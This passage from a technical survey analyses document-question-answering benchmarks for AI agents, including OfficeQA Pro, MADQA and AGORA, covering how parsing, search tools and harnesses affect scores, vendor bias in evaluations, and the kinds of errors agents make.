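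Models' reports about their own sources may be more informative in simple cases. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), models read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then replaced the document in the models' internal state with one about something else. The models could quote the new document, but they still reported that their answer had come from the document they were given. This suggests that they were not just comparing the answer with the new text. However, the test used one short document, and keeping track of sources is much harder for an agent that has opened fifty files.

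Altering a source is harder in a large collection than in a single passage. A figure in the Treasury Bulletins may appear in several issues, so an agent that gives the original value may have found an unedited copy. Evaluators would have to change every copy and any totals that depend on the figure. CorporateBench is better suited to this, because its builders could change a fact in the company's database and regenerate the affected documents. In AGORA, the checking code could calculate the new gold answer.

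### When the labels miss a valid page

The main objection to page-level scores is that annotators may not have found every page that supports an answer. In the earlier example, the evidence set contains A12 and B3. If B7 gives the same figure as B3, an agent that correctly cites A12 and B7 still gets a Page F1 of 0.5. Such overlap is likely in a series of annual reports, where each issue may repeat figures from the last.

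MADQA's annotators marked the smallest set of pages needed for each answer, but they couldn't search the whole collection for other pages that also supported it. The builders later reviewed only the questions that every model and person got wrong, so they missed any question that an agent answered correctly from an unlisted page.

The human results don't show how common the problem is. People using the same search tool as the agents answered 82.2% of the questions correctly and had a Page F1 of 79.3%. If most of their wrong answers also had wrong citations, the labels could be nearly complete. But if they often found the right page and misread it, the citations for their correct answers must have matched the labels less well, and pages missing from the labels could be one reason.

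People can't judge every document in a large collection, so search researchers have long used pooling. According to *Establishing a Foundation for Tetun Ad-Hoc Text Retrieval* (2024), Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen introduced the method for this reason. Several search systems answer the same query, the evaluators combine their top results, and people judge only the documents in this pool. A relevant document that one system misses may still enter the pool through another.

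*NeuCLIRBench* (2025) used pools of this kind, which included at least the top 20 documents from each submitted set of results. *From Intent to Improvement* (2026) combined the top 20 results from 15 systems and used an LLM to judge the resulting 24,908 query-candidate pairs. Using an LLM makes it practical to label larger pools, but adds the LLM's errors to the labels.

Pooling can still be unfair to a new system, because a good document that none of the earlier systems found has no label and usually counts as irrelevant. Bykov combined several incomplete sources of labels in Q2D-Web, and the search engines ranked in much the same order whichever set of labels he used. That is reassuring for comparisons between engines, but every engine's score could still be too low if all the sets missed the same pages.

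For a benchmark like MADQA, the builders could pool the pages cited by all the tested agents and check each unlisted page that accompanied a correct answer. If B7 proved a valid substitute for B3, they could add {A12, B7} as a second evidence set and score each agent against whichever set it matched better. They would have to repeat the check when a new agent cited an unlisted page, and rescore the older agents if they added that page.

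## How much of a score is due to the model, and how much to document conversion, search and software?

A benchmark score measures a whole system, which includes the model, the format of the documents, the search tools, and the harness (the software that runs the model, gives it tools and limits its steps). Researchers estimate each part's contribution by changing only that part. In March 2026, replacing raw PDFs with parsed text raised GPT-5.4's score on OfficeQA Pro by 20 percentage points. In AGORA, moving GPT-5.5 to a different harness raised its score by 13 points. Changes of this size can exceed the gaps between leading models, so a score is weak evidence of a model's ability unless we know the rest of the system.

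### Removing one difficulty at a time

Databricks ran each agent on OfficeQA Pro under four conditions. The agent received either the whole archive or only the oracle pages, which annotators had marked as needed for the question. With the oracle pages, the agent didn't have to search. The documents were either raw PDFs or text from Databricks' own parser, ai_parse_document. *OfficeQA Pro* reports these scores for March 2026.

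| Agent's model | Whole archive, PDFs | Whole archive, parsed | Oracle pages, PDFs | Oracle pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

These gains can't be added together to measure how much failure parsing and search cause. Parsed text raised GPT-5.4's score by 20.3 points and oracle pages raised it by 18.8, a total of about 39, but the two together raised it by only 29.3 points.

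The gains from parsed text and oracle pages overlap. GPT-5.4 solved 48 of the 133 questions without either. Compared with that baseline, it solved 27 more with parsed text, 25 more with oracle pages, and 39 more with both. The separate gains add up to 52, which is 13 more than the joint gain. If help never made a question harder, then either kind alone was enough for at least 13 of the questions the model had missed, because those questions count in both separate gains but only once in the joint gain. The number is higher if some questions needed both, since those count only in the joint gain.

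The likely reason is that parsing and searching overlap here. The PDFs had no text layer, so an agent couldn't search them for a word until it had converted the pages itself. Parsed files therefore make both searching and reading easier. Oracle pages also make parsing easier, because the agent has only a few pages to convert and can try several methods on each.

The share of failures we assign to each stage depends on which stage we fix first. If we give GPT-5.4 parsed text first, parsing accounts for 27 failures and search for the other 12. If we start with the oracle pages, search accounts for 25 and parsing for 14. Neither order is more correct. For a company that has already converted its files, the relevant figure is the 12 additional questions that perfect search could help the model answer correctly.

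Claude Opus 4.6 gained 8 questions from parsed text, 17 from oracle pages and 25 from both together, so its joint gain equals the sum of its separate gains. This doesn't prove that its parsing and search failures were separate, because the totals would also match if either kind of help fixed five questions and five others needed both. Gemini 3.1 Pro falls between the other two models, with separate gains of 15 and 28 and a joint gain of 38, which is 5 less than their sum. Some of these differences may also be due to chance.

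The experiment also casts doubt on a figure that *OfficeQA Pro* gives, a 40–50% failure rate from parsing errors when agents work from the original PDFs. If this means 40–50% of all failures, switching to parsed text removed a much smaller share, a net 8 of Claude's 69 failures, 27 of GPT-5.4's 85 and 15 of Gemini's 109. The two findings may be compatible, because Databricks' parser also makes mistakes, and an agent that reads a number correctly can still use the wrong formula.

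The paper's summary reports that parsed documents gave agents an average relative gain of 16.1%, which seems to understate the parser's effect. That figure matches the runs with oracle pages. When agents had the whole archive, which is the benchmark's normal condition, the average relative gain was about 44%.

### What is left when search and parsing are easy

Even when given the parsed text of the pages needed to answer each question (the "oracle pages"), Claude failed 44 of the 133 questions and GPT-5.4 failed 46. Better search could not fix these failures. According to *OfficeQA Pro*, most of the remaining errors came from rounding too early or from choosing the wrong formula for a statistical question. About four questions depend on charts, which the parsed text leaves out.

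Missing values from the web seem to explain only a small part of the rest. Databricks also gave the parsed oracle pages to the models in a single call, without an agent. Adding web search to that setup raised scores by only 3 to 7 points, although 22% of the questions need an outside value. The models may have remembered some of these values, such as inflation indexes, and failed other questions for different reasons.

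Faults in the benchmark could also explain some of the remaining failures. Parsewise, a company that sells document analysis, tested its product on OfficeQA Pro in July 2026 and identified 15 questions whose official answers were out of date because later bulletins had revised the figures. That would be 11% of the benchmark. An agent that found the newest figure, as the instructions require, would be marked wrong on these questions. Parsewise has an interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check its claim against the public bulletins.

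If Parsewise is right, the oracle-page scores overstate how much better search would help. An agent given the marked pages doesn't have to search for them, but it also sees only the version of a figure that the benchmark counts as correct, so some of the gain would come from never seeing the later revision.

### Which parser?

Databricks converted the whole archive with three parsers and ran its own research agent on each version, using the same three models. Average accuracy was 50.4% with Databricks' ai_parse_document, 38.4% with the open-source Docling, and 31.1% with a commercial parser from Unstructured. Converting the archive cost $178 with Databricks' parser and $2,670 with Unstructured's. Answering a question cost an average of $5.29 with Databricks' text and $8.18 with Docling's, probably because the agent wasted fewer steps on garbled tables in Databricks' version.

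A 19-point gap between commercial parsers is plausible, because a parser can read every digit correctly and still ruin a table by shifting a column. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (2026) compared damaging a page's structure with erasing an equal area of the page. The structural damage made it much harder for search software to find the relevant passage, and errors carried through to the answers.

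Other companies' tests rank the parsers differently. On a table benchmark that Unstructured published in March 2026, its own best configuration came first, scoring 0.813 for putting text in the right row and column. Docling's default version scored 0.659, Databricks' parser 0.623, and the two LlamaParse versions 0.578 and 0.409. *ParseBench* (2026), from the company behind LlamaParse, ranks LlamaParse first, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash (71.0%) and the parser Reducto (67.8%). In *ParseBench-2* (2026), released in November, three versions of LlamaParse take the top three places.

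These results can all be correct, because Unstructured scored the placement of text in tables, ParseBench also scores charts and formatting, and Databricks measured whether an agent reached the right answer. The companies also used different documents and different versions of the products. But each vendor's product came first on its own test, so any one of these rankings is weak evidence for a buyer. Databricks's end-to-end measure is the most useful of the three, since a parsing error matters only if it changes an answer, but its ranking covers only Treasury Bulletins.

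*Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (2026) compared six parsers by keeping the search method fixed and measuring how well it found the right page in financial documents. The free parser pdfplumber ranked first overall. Unstructured ranked in the middle and was about 100 times slower than the fastest parsers. The study didn't include Databricks' parser. Most of the six extract text that a PDF already contains, so they would be of little use on a scan.

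The quality of the scans also affects scores, much more for some agents than for others. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) has 70 questions about the federal accounts behind OfficeQA Pro V2. The agents were given only page images and the same document reader, made by Reducto. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 73% of its attempts with clear scans but only 25% with very blurry ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 62% with clear scans and 60% with very blurry ones. Which of the two agents ranked higher therefore depended on the quality of the scans.

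The same study gives some outside evidence on Databricks' parsed text. While checking draft questions, the researchers gave that text to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It solved 23 of the 70 questions and gave a wrong answer that they had anticipated on 39. In the final test, the same model succeeded on 42% of its attempts using the scans and Reducto's reader. These results don't allow a fair comparison of the parsers, because the researchers revised some of the questions and pages in between, and the anticipated answers also covered mistakes other than parsing errors, such as reading the neighbouring row. But they do show that a task can still be hard when the agent has parsed text.

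### Table formats, search tools and repeated attempts

Databricks also used its research agent to test smaller design choices, always with its own parsed text. One was how to write tables as plain text. HTML can nest table headings. Markdown is shorter but allows only one row of headings, so Databricks joined the levels into labels such as "Sept 30, 1990 > Currency > Total".

The results in *OfficeQA Pro* don't support a general preference for HTML or Markdown. *OfficeQA Pro* concludes that HTML is slightly better because it gave higher scores for 7 of the 11 models, but for three of those seven the difference was a single question. The average score across all 11 models was slightly higher with Markdown (43.5% to 43.1%).

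Table format can still affect how two particular models compare. Claude Opus 4.6 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.5, by 57.1% to 46.6% with HTML tables, but both scored 55.6% with Markdown tables. One run in each format is not enough to tell whether Opus 4.5 handles HTML badly or was unlucky.

The choice of search tool had a clearer effect. File search looks for exact words or patterns and lets the agent open the files that contain them. Vector search splits the documents into passages, represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, and returns the passages closest to the query. Databricks compared the two in March 2026.

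| Search tools | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search | 51.1% | 57.1% | 42.9% | 50.4% |
| Vector search | 39.1% | 45.9% | 26.3% | 37.1% |
| Vector search with labelled passages | 49.6% | 49.6% | 33.8% | 44.3% |
| File search and labelled vector search | 51.9% | 53.4% | 45.1% | 50.1% |

Plain vector search did badly because it could return the middle of a table without its title or column headings. Adding the bulletin's date, the page header and the table's title to each passage recovered about half of the loss. *OfficeQA Pro* recommends combining vector search with file search as the best balance of quality and cost. The combination was 6–13% cheaper than file search alone for GPT-5.4 and Claude, but it cost more for Gemini and didn't raise the average score.

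Databricks also ran agents four times on each question and took the most common answer, which gave modest gains, mainly for the weaker agents. Voting helps when an agent's mistakes vary from run to run, since the correct answer can then win with only two of the four votes, but it can't fix mistakes the agent makes every time, which seem to be common with scanned documents. Tambi and colleagues ran ten agents three times on each of their 70 questions. In 72 of the 700 agent-question pairs, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times.

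### Searching once or many times

Whether a model searches once or repeatedly affects its score much more than which search tool it uses. *Agentic Search* (2026), a product announcement from the AI company Mistral, reports the company's own test on OfficeQA Pro in August 2026. The model GLM-5.2 answered 6.3% of the questions correctly with a single search, 43.6% with repeated searches, and 51.9% when it also had tools for opening documents and moving around in them.

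In one of Mistral's examples, the agent had to search more than once to find total U.S. defence spending for calendar year 1953. The first search returned bulletins that each covered part of the year, and a system limited to that search had figures only for January to June. The agent searched again, found the February 1954 bulletin, which prints all 12 months in one table, and added the monthly figures to get $44,463 million.

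The choice of model still mattered a great deal when the tools were the same. Mistral's own Medium 3.5 scored about 1.5% with a single search and 28.6% with the full set of tools, 23 points behind GLM-5.2. Good search tools raised both models' scores but widened the gap between them, probably because a stronger model makes better use of the chance to search again.

Mistral also notes that GLM-5.2 scored 41.4% in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, in tests by Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Mistral credits its own tools with the 10.5-point difference. This claim is less convincing because different companies ran the two tests and may have prepared the documents differently.

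Kapa, a company that sells search over company knowledge, tested seven search methods on 1,000 real queries from its customers' systems. It scored whether each method returned the right passages, and didn't mark the final answers. Bauer (2026), in *Benchmarking retrieval for agents on messy real-world company knowledge*, reports that standard methods without an agent scored between 0.41 and 0.56. An agent running on OpenAI's Sol model with only a keyword search scored 0.61, the same as Kapa's standard product, but took about five times as long. Kapa's own search agent scored 0.65. Bauer points out that Kapa built all seven methods. The keyword result is still informative, because that method scored well and Kapa has no reason to favour it.

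Better search doesn't always produce better answers. Mixedbread, another search company, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 33 tasks from a benchmark of law-firm documents. The model scored 55 whether it used ordinary file search, Mixedbread's search engine or Mixedbread's search agent, but token use fell from 80.6 million to 23 million. On those tasks, the model could apparently make up for poorer search tools by using more tokens, at a higher cost.

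### A bigger archive, or a messier one?

AGORA helps isolate the effect of search because every agent receives the same converted text. Guo and colleagues tested three models on 104 of the benchmark's questions, with the files arranged in three ways. In the normal arrangement, the agent gets only the collection for the question's field. In the others, it gets all eight collections, either in separate folders or mixed together in a single folder.

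| Arrangement of the files | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field's collection | 54.8% | 46.2% | 11.5% |
| All eight, in separate folders | 56.7% | 40.4% | 6.7% |
| All eight, in one folder | 38.5% | 37.5% | 3.8% |

GPT-5.5 did worse in the last row because it lost the folders. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall in that row to the larger search space, but the agents had just as many files in the middle row, and GPT-5.5 did no worse there than with a single collection. With folders, it could presumably answer a question about livestock companies by searching only under finance.

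DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, answered six fewer questions correctly when the extra files were added in folders, and only three fewer still when the folders were removed. Differences this small could be due to chance, but GPT-5.5's loss of 19 questions is less likely to be. For a company with well-organized folders, the size of the archive may matter less than the single-folder result suggests.

### The same model in different harnesses

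Guo and colleagues ran the same 104 questions in three harnesses. AGORA's normal harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. OpenHands and OpenClaw are fuller systems with more tools.

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 54.8% | 46.2% | 11.5% |
| OpenClaw | 60.6% | 41.3% | did not finish reliably |
| OpenHands | 68.3% | 51.9% | 2.9% |

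A richer harness therefore does not help every model. GPT-5.5 gained in both cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained in one and lost in the other, and the small Qwen model fell from 12 correct answers to 3. More tools bring longer instructions and more choices, which a small model may not handle well.

The ranking of the models stayed the same, as Guo and colleagues point out, but these three models were far apart to begin with. The harness test left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led GPT-5.5 by less than five points in AGORA's main results. GPT-5.5's biggest weakness in those results was in business, and its score on the 13 business questions in the harness test rose from 5 to 10 when it moved to OpenHands. At least part of that weakness may therefore have come from the harness. GPT-5.5's most common failure in the main test was running out of time or room in the context window, which a harness can also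 help with.

The OfficeQA Pro results also suggest that software lowered the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came last in March 2026. When Databricks gave it the parsed oracle pages in a single call with web search, it answered 56.4% of the questions correctly, but as an agent in Google's own harness, Gemini CLI, it answered only 46.6% from the same pages. With the whole parsed archive, it scored 29.3% in Gemini CLI and 42.9% in Databricks' research agent. It was still behind Claude and GPT-5.4 in the research agent, but by at least 8 points instead of at least 25.

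The opposite happened to Claude Opus 4.6 with raw PDFs. It scored 36.1% when given the oracle pages in a single call and 60.9% as an agent. In the single call it had to read the page images itself, but as an agent it could use text-recognition programs. A harness can therefore hide a model's strength or make up for its weakness, so a ranking from one setup may not hold in another.

### The results on OfficeQA Pro V2

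On V2, Databricks compared Genie, the agent it sells for answering questions about company data, with the model makers' own harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In its results from the summer of 2026, the average accuracy of four leading models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) rose by 15.3 points, from 37.5% in the makers' harnesses to 52.8% in Genie. For a different set of five models, it rose by 24.0 points from 26.0%.

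Mixedbread's *Introducing Toast 1* (2026) lists Databricks' scores and costs model by model. Five of the models in that list reproduce the 26.0% average.

| Model | Maker's harness | Cost per attempt | Genie | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 45% | $38.00 | 60% | $4.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | $4.68 | 58.6% | $8.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.2% | $1.26 | 53.4% | $1.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.7% | $5.00 | 40% | $5.51 |
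| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15% | $0.12 | 38.8% | $0.60 |

Only Fable 5 and Sol are in both sets. The other three models in the table started at 21% or lower and gained between 24 and 32 points, which is why the average gain is larger for the five-model set. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are only in the four-model set, must have gained about 10 points on average. The 24-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much Genie improves the strongest models' scores.

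Databricks says Genie gives better results at lower cost. This is true if the buyer can choose any model, since Terra in Genie beat Fable 5 in Claude Code at less than a twentieth of the price. For a given model, Genie was cheaper only with Fable 5, which tended to get stuck in loops trying to parse documents without Genie. The other four models cost more in Genie, and Luna cost five times as much.

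The costs also exclude converting the archive beforehand. At the price Databricks paid for OfficeQA Pro, converting V2's 120,000 pages would cost about $240. Over a single run of 90 questions, that is about $2.70 per question, more than Terra's entire cost in Genie. The conversion cost per question would be negligible for a company that asks thousands of questions about the same files.

The bigger problem is that Genie worked from pre-parsed documents and Claude Code and Codex did not, so the comparison changes both the agent and its input. Databricks says the parsing contributed significantly to Genie's gain. On OfficeQA Pro, parsed text alone raised the scores of the model makers' own harnesses by an average of 12.5 points. Some of Genie's advantage on V2 would probably disappear if Claude Code and Codex received the same parsed files, which Databricks has published.

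The model still matters in these results, since scores within Genie range from 38.8% to 60%. Tambi and colleagues found a similar spread in their October 2026 test on scans from the same archive. Opus 5.5 beat Sonnet 5.5 by 23 points in Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Terra by 35 points in Codex.

A harness can also gain points by exploiting the formatting conventions of one archive. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the Treasury Bulletins, 95% of the lines that state a unit, such as "millions", come right before a table. A developer who notices this could tell the agent always to look for the unit just above the table. That rule would help on new questions about the same bulletins but could fail on files that put the unit in a footnote. By contrast, an instruction to track every figure's unit would be useful for any collection.

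Zhu and colleagues test for such dependence by changing how a benchmark presents its material without changing the tasks. On 21 programming tasks, an automatically improved harness scored 8.6 points higher than the original. When they changed the formatting of the task descriptions and the order of fields in the tools' output, the gain shrank to 3.8 points. The same check on Genie or Mistral's tools would show how much of their advantage depends on the layout of Treasury documents.

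### The Grounded Reasoning Cup

Databricks first used V2 in a live competition in San Francisco on 17 June 2026. Eleven university teams had spent about two months building agents with OfficeQA as practice material. Each team had to use models from one company, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They received the new archive 36 hours before the start, then had six 15-minute rounds of 15 questions each.

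Databricks' *Evaluating AI Agents Live at the Grounded Reasoning Cup* reports an average gap of 30.4 points between the best and worst teams using the same model, which it presents as evidence that performance depends on the full system as well as the model. The teams averaged 41.1%, and Stanford won with 63.3%, or 57 of the 90 questions. About 19% of the questions had no correct answer from any team.

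The conclusion is probably right, but the number is hard to interpret. The rules fixed only the model family, and the third-placed team, Yale, combined two versions of Gemini. The comparison also uses only the extremes, the best team and the worst. Teams could have people review answers, so some of the gap may reflect the students' own work on the day.

The time limit and a bonus for the first team to answer each question correctly made the competition partly a test of speed. In March 2026, agents working from PDFs had taken an average of 24 minutes per OfficeQA Pro question, so a team that hadn't prepared the documents in advance had little chance of finishing a round. The University of Massachusetts Amherst came second by running three fast agents in parallel and using another model call to pick the best answer. Stanford switched off its checking agent for most of the second half to answer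 faster, which may have reduced its accuracy.

Stanford's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, one of the four combinations behind the 37.5% average. The team had traced its agent's mistakes on OfficeQA and written more than 100 sets of instructions to prevent them, on topics such as how to find the right table and what common financial terms mean. It also let the agent return to the original PDF when the parsed text was incomplete. This suggests that a small team with an ordinary harness can get much of the benefit of a specialized product. But Databricks cautions that the live scores aren't directly comparable with its own tests, in which a fixed agent runs once without human intervention.

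### Vendors as examiners

Databricks sells both the parser and the agent that do best in its own published comparisons. It also chose the documents, wrote the research agent and decided how to configure the competing parsers. These choices can affect the results even when made in good faith, because engineers know their own product's best settings and may not know a competitor's. A company also has little reason to publish a test that its product loses. The prizes in Databricks' *Grounded Reasoning Cup* were credits for the company's own services, worth $100,000.

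There are also good reasons to take the results seriously. Databricks has released the questions, documents and scoring code for both benchmarks, and a fixed program marks the answers, so competitors can check the results. Databricks also probably put its own parser at a disadvantage when it chose the questions for OfficeQA Pro, because it left out those that both reference agents had solved with the parsed text.

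A competitor has also beaten the best Genie result on Databricks' own benchmark, V2, by 10 points. Mixedbread reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 70% with the help of Mixedbread's search agent, Toast 1, at $1.18 per attempt. Other companies' products can evidently do well on V2 too, although Mixedbread ran this evaluation itself and took the 33% baseline for Codex from Databricks.

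Other vendors' claims are based on much smaller differences. Parsewise scored 58.65% on OfficeQA Pro in July 2026 and said this beat every reported result from a leading model. The next best was Fable 5 with 57.90%, one question fewer.

None of these outside tests repeats Databricks' comparison of three parsers or its comparison of Genie with the model makers' harnesses. Tambi and colleagues come closest to an independent test on the V2 archive, but they wrote new questions and have commercial ties to Reducto and to Veris, whose simulated Dropbox holds the files. AGORA's harness test is the most neutral evidence that the software around a model matters, because its builders were not testing their own harness. In a useful replication, a tester with no product in the comparison would give Claude Code, Codex and Genie the same V2 files, converted by several parsers.

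## What mistakes do agents make?

An agent can make a mistake at any stage from opening a file to writing its answer, and a wrong answer rarely shows where the error occurred. Three benchmark papers therefore sort agents' failures by cause. *OfficeQA Pro* describes the causes with examples but gives hardly any counts. MADQA and AGORA give counts, but their classification rules differ so much that the same failure can fall into different categories.

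### Parsing errors and charts

The Treasury Bulletin of February 1950 has a table of monthly budget expenditures from 1940 to 1943. *OfficeQA Pro* shows a parsed version of this table in which the figures for July 1941 and May 1942 are wrong. An agent that adds up the months of 1941 or 1942 from this text will get the wrong total even if it does everything else correctly.

A shifted column can be harder to notice than a misread digit. In a table for September 1990, total currency outstanding is $297,502,055,199, and the next column gives Federal Reserve notes alone, $296,913,774,209. If a parser moved the headings one column over, an agent could report the second number as the total. That answer would be only 0.2% too low, so it would look reasonable and be marked correct at a 1% tolerance. Three headings in the same table also have footnotes. Parsers sometimes lose footnotes, and the agent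 then can't tell what a heading includes.

Old scans seem to cause more of these errors, though not equally for every model. In March 2026, when models received the right PDF pages in a single call, GPT-5.4 did about 15% worse on questions about documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on questions about later ones. The gap was about 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions about older documents may also be harder in other ways.

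Agents can misread charts even when the image is clean. According to *OfficeQA Pro*, they can't make out enough detail in dense financial charts and struggle to follow a trend line precisely. If a chart's vertical axis covers $500 billion in 400 pixels, an error of one pixel changes the reading by $1.25 billion, so an agent can't give an exact answer unless the chart also prints its values. Asking how many peaks a line has is fairer, but the agent still has to tell a small peak from a flat stretch.

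In parsed text, the chart may be missing or separated from the text that explains it, so the agent may never find it.

Failures on chart questions account for little of the low scores. An agent that failed every chart question would lose 3 points on OfficeQA Pro and 7 on V2. In MADQA, 15% of questions involve a visual feature such as a chart, stamp or checkbox, but its error counts don't list these questions separately.

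### Missing a document

Retrieval can fail because the agent uses the wrong document or stops before finding all the documents it needs. The second mistake is easy to make on one AGORA question, which asks for the average yearly growth of investment in a renewable energy technology in Germany, using exactly three ministry publications, one for each year. The publication for the middle year is a short English-language note, while the latest figure is in a German brief. An agent that misses the note can still calculate a plausible growth rate from the first and last figures. Guo and colleagues call this incomplete inspection.

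Agents have more trouble finding some kinds of documents than others. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reports that the four best agents on MADQA correctly answered 92% of questions about events and 74% of questions about financial documents. Financial documents also had the highest rate of retrieval failures. They are long and full of similar tables, while an event notice usually names its event, date and place.

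The same four agents made more mistakes on questions that need several pages of one document, with an error rate of about 35%, compared with about 13% on questions with one evidence page.

The paper attributes much of this difficulty to differences in meaning between the evidence pages, which it measured using the same kind of number lists as vector search. Averaged over five models, accuracy was 72.4% when the pages were most alike and 34.8% when they were least alike. A page about one topic may contain no words that would lead an agent to a page about another.

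A fall this large appears only in questions whose evidence lies in a single document. The comparison is between groups of just 29 and 23 questions, so the lower figure could easily be off by 15 or 20 points. Accuracy also doesn't fall steadily between the two extremes, since the fourth of the five groups did better than the third. Across all 186 single-document questions, the correlation between distance in meaning and accuracy was −0.26, so distance accounts for about 7% of the variation in accuracy. In the 186 questions that span several documents, accuracy fell less, from 80.0% to 72.4%.

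Those cross-document questions were also easier overall, at 75.7% against 61.2%. The builders suggest this is because they often require an explicit comparison, such as which of two events comes first, which makes it clear what the agent should look for. A question about one long report may not indicate that half of the answer is 60 pages further on.

### Superseded figures

Agents can easily miss the Treasury's later corrections. The September 2013 bulletin gives figures for U.S. liabilities to foreigners in March, May and June of that year. The December issue revises all three, but nothing on the September page shows that its figures are out of date.

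Agents on OfficeQA Pro often stop at the first plausible number they find, even though their instructions are to use the latest revised value unless the question says otherwise. *OfficeQA Pro* gives no count of these failures but lists them first among the remaining problems. In the summer of 2026, Databricks reported that newer models tested on V2 still had trouble finding the latest figures.

When an agent uses an outdated figure, the mistake is hard to catch because the cited page supports the figure and the calculation may be correct. Parsewise's list of 15 allegedly outdated gold answers suggests that benchmark builders can make the same mistake.

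This mistake is also hard to avoid. An agent can normally stop searching when it finds the figure, but here it must also check that no later issue changes it. That means looking through the following bulletins until the month no longer appears in the table. A question that uses two years of monthly figures may need this check for every month, although the agent can check several months in one later issue.

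*OfficeQA Pro* found that forcing agents to check for revised figures often made their answers worse. The extra searches bring more tables into the context window. As it fills, the agent loses track of figures it has already confirmed and searches for them again, adding more text. When it reaches its step limit, it uses approximations in the final calculation, so an instruction meant to correct one figure can introduce errors in several others.

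The agent's design may contribute to this. Databricks' research agent could take up to 200 steps but kept only its 30 most recent messages, so it would lose a figure it had confirmed early unless it wrote the figure down again. Its Python environment preserved stored values between steps, so one simple remedy to test would be saving each confirmed figure there, with the date of the issue it came from. Another would be searching the newest issues first, so that the first plausible number is more likely to be right.

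The Medicare question in V2 shows how an agent can miss the latest figure in a table. Each annual statement gives spending for its own year and the year before, and the agent must take each year's figure from the prior-year column of the following year's statement. The first-reported figure is more prominent. The rule is hard to apply to the last year, because Databricks lists the statements for 1990 to 1994 as the sources, but a revised figure for 1994 would appear in the 1995 statement.

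### The right page but the wrong figure

An agent can find the right page and still take a number that differs slightly from the one it needs. One OfficeQA Pro question requires adjusting defence spending for inflation using the annual average of the consumer price index, without seasonal adjustment. An agent could easily use the index for a single month or the seasonally adjusted series instead. *OfficeQA Pro* lists the use of such imprecise price figures and of alternative definitions of the same statistic as common errors.

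To answer an AGORA question about Japanese housing surveys, the agent needs the share of people who found their home or builder online. The question explicitly warns against using a nearby survey item about digital activity in general. If the agent uses that item anyway, its error could fit two of Guo and colleagues' categories. It could count as misidentifying the evidence, because the agent took the wrong value from the right file, or as failing to follow instructions, because the agent ignored a stated requirement.

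On V2, agents also misjudge what an entity includes or how detailed a category is. In the question about five agencies' combined spending, the agent has to add up each agency's individual accounts. If it leaves out an account or assigns one to the wrong department, the total can be wrong even when every figure it reads is accurate.

### Calculation errors

Agents usually calculate with code, so they seldom make slips in arithmetic. They more often choose the wrong formula or round too soon. *OfficeQA Pro* gives the example of using the sample variance where the question calls for the population variance. For *n* values *x*ᵢ with mean *x̄*, these are

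population variance = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / *n*

sample variance = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1).

Population variance is correct when the data cover every case of interest, and sample variance is correct when the data are a sample from a larger group. With five annual figures, the sample variance is 25% larger, so an agent that chose the wrong one would be marked wrong even with a generous tolerance.

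Rounding too early causes smaller errors, but they can still fail an exact match. Suppose an agent has to adjust 1953 defence spending of $44,463 million for inflation by multiplying it by 1.907. The correct result is about $84,791 million. If the agent first rounds the factor to 1.91, it gets $84,924 million, which is 0.16% too high. Agents sometimes round early even when the question includes an instruction not to.

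In AGORA, some models reported growth of 151% instead of 51% because they did not subtract 1 from the growth factor.

### Counting the errors

MADQA has the largest published count of agent errors. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* sorted 3,273 wrong answers by type, out of 8,499 answers from 17 agents. After an answer was marked wrong, a program classified the error by comparing the agent's citations with the evidence set. The last column below shows each count recalculated as a share of all answers.

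| Type of error | Rule | Count | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | Cites no document from the evidence set | 1,167 | 35.7% | 13.7% |
| Right page misread | Cites at least one page from the evidence set | 941 | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Wrong page | Cites a right document but no right page | 753 | 23.0% | 8.9% |
| Refusal | Gives no answer | 412 | 12.6% | 4.8% |

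A fixed rule makes the count easy to repeat, but it mislabels some errors. For example, the question about Minnesota's permit revenue needs pages from two reports. If an agent finds only the 2018 report and cites the correct page, the program records a misreading because the agent cited part of the evidence set, even though it read that page correctly and never opened the second report. The misreading category therefore includes some retrieval failures, probably most often on multi-hop questions. The builders could separate these by counting an error as a misreading only if the agent cited every page in the evidence set.

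The share of errors that are refusals depends heavily on one weak model, GPT-4.1 Nano. It gave no answer to 48.2% of the 500 questions, and these roughly 241 refusals are well over half of the total. Without this model, refusals would make up only about 6% of the errors.

The paper also says that 87.4% of the errors are failures of retrieval, navigation or comprehension and not "hallucination or refusal". The count can't support the claim about hallucination, because the program has no category for it. If an agent invents an answer and cites an unrelated file, the program records this as using the wrong document.

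Guo and colleagues annotated the trace of every failed AGORA run. Besides the three categories already described, they used one for hallucination and one for exhausted budgets, which covers running out of time, turns or room in the context window. They report each category as a share of all 362 questions, not as a share of the errors.

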